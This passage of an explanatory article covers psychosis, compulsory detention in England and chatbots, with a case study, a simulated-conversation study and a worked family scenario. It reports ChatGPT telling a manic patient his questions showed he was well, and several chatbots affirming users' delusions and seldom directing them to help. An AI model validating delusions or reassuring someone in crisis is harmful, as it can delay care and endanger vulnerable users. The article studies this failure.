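Shah and Morrin's case shows how detention can help. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history had become manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. His partner and a friend were worried and went with him to the emergency department. He refused the antipsychotic olanzapine, partly because of what ChatGPT had told him. Doctors judged that he couldn't decide about admission and detained him under Section 2.

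His care plan on the ward included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Shah and Morrin acknowledge that this limited his right to receive information, but they considered it justified because he lacked capacity to decide whether to use the chatbot, and because the ban was temporary and under review. A ban like this is much easier to defend than a relative secretly blocking an account. When he went home, the restriction continued with his consent.

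He improved over two weeks, and staff ended the detention. Later, during a voluntary stay in a private hospital, he refused olanzapine again. This time, doctors judged that he had capacity and stopped prescribing it, and he continued to recover. Sleep, medication, time away from drugs and time away from the chatbot may all have helped, so the case can't show what the ban achieved.

When researchers interviewed people a year after compulsory admission in England, only about 40% thought it had been justified. Detention can also cause people to lose their jobs or homes and make them less willing to ask for help again.

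The most worrying evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the economist Natalia Emanuel and two colleagues studied people whom some doctors would have detained and others would not. Chance largely determined which doctor a person saw. In these borderline cases, detention roughly doubled both the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months and the risk of being charged with a violent crime. The finding doesn't apply to people whom almost any doctor would detain, but it is a strong reason not to seek detention only as a precaution.

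Voluntary admission or care at home avoids some of this harm. In *The Mental Health Act (1983)*, Avon and Wiltshire Mental Health Partnership NHS Trust promises patients that staff will make every effort to arrange one of these before considering detention.

### When the chatbot makes the referral

A chatbot can suggest a helpline or a doctor as soon as someone describes a crisis, even if no relative is awake, but the person still has to contact them. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to connect ChatGPT users with licensed therapists. A direct link could remove a step, but a suitable therapist would still have to be available. No published trial appears to show how often people get care after a chatbot refers them.

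Chatbots also fail to refer users to help when they should. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a test of simulated mental health conversations in which models directed the user to help in only about 40% of the replies where a referral was appropriate.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a delusion makes a chatbot less likely to act on distress. A language model played 30 invented people in conversations with six chatbots. Each conversation began casually, but the person became more distressed and eventually expressed thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. In one version the person was only distressed, while in the other the same distress was part of a delusion, such as a belief that self-harm served a spiritual purpose.

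The models recognised the distress about equally well in both versions, but they were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the person to help when the distress was part of a delusion. The problem grew as a model accepted more of the person's false premises. Being warm towards the person didn't have the same effect.

In the delusional conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies. A large Llama model from Meta did so in 41%, and three smaller models in 53% to 61%. Telling a model to assess the user's distress before replying didn't solve the problem. Telling it to look for delusions and plan its response helped only partly. Real people may write differently from simulated ones, and companies have released newer models since.

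Shah and Morrin's patient experienced the same failure when he asked ChatGPT what mania was. It treated his question as evidence that he was well, telling him that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". He later wrote that a different language model, given the same prompt, suggested that he speak to a doctor or other healthcare professional.

A chatbot's advice to get help is therefore worth taking seriously, and a relative can mention it to someone who trusts the chatbot more than their family. But a chatbot's reassurance shouldn't delay a call to a doctor, especially if it comes from the conversation in which the delusion developed.

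### Daniel and Ruth, from first worry to follow-up

Suppose Daniel and Ruth live in England. In mid-March, Ruth tells Daniel she is worried about his sleep and would like him to see their family doctor. He says he can't spare the morning. She tells him she will ring the surgery herself and describe what she has seen.

The receptionist says she can't discuss Daniel. Ruth explains that she only wants to pass on information, and the doctor rings back that afternoon. The MDU, an organisation that supports British doctors, covers almost the same situation in *Confidentiality and mental health*. It advises the doctor to tell the patient's wife at the start that he may have to pass on what she says. Ruth agrees to this because Daniel already knows about the call.

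The doctor offers Daniel an appointment about his sleep, and he declines it. He is sleeping only four hours a night, but he is eating and isn't threatening anyone, so the doctor doesn't think he needs an urgent assessment. Ruth finds this maddening, but the decision is probably right. The doctor tells her which changes would make the situation urgent and gives her the number of the early psychosis service, which can advise her even though Daniel won't see anyone.

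On 23 March, Daniel sleeps two hours. He says the van across the road is watching him and that he must drive to London overnight to deliver the device to the government. Ruth rings NHS 111 and chooses the mental health option. A crisis team arrives that evening, and she lets them in. Daniel talks willingly about his sleep and accepts a sleeping tablet, but refuses other medication and won't go to hospital. The team arranges to return in the morning. Ruth tells Daniel she is keeping the car keys until then.

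At 4 a.m., he finds the spare key and drives away. Ruth rings 999 because he could kill himself or someone else on the road. She says that he is ill and unarmed and has barely slept for three weeks. She asks that the officers explain who they are, because he is frightened of government agents. They find him at a motorway service station and take him to a hospital.

Two doctors and an approved mental health professional assess him there. They offer him voluntary admission, which he refuses, and then detain him under Section 2. Daniel is furious with Ruth and tells the ward not to speak to her. She still gives the staff her dated account, including the caffeine tablets and his aunt's illness, and asks them to tell him she will visit whenever he likes.

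Ten days later, he is sleeping and lets her come to a meeting with his doctor. Before he goes home, they should ask:

- Which medicines should he take, for how long, and who will review them?
- Which early signs should prompt a call, and to whom?
- When will the early psychosis service first see him?
- Can he use a chatbot for work, and what should he do if the old conversation starts again?
- When can he safely and legally drive?

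Daniel may be ashamed, or still angry about the police. He may also need time to grieve for a discovery that made him feel important. Ruth can apologise for the fright without pretending she was wrong to call. When he is well enough, they can agree on what she should do if he stops sleeping again.

He might instead refuse all follow-up. If he has capacity and the hospital no longer has grounds to detain him, he is free to do so, even if everyone thinks he is making a mistake. Ruth can ask whether he would accept one phone call a fortnight, or a visit to the family doctor to discuss only his sleep. She can also ring the crisis team if he starts sleeping two hours a night again.
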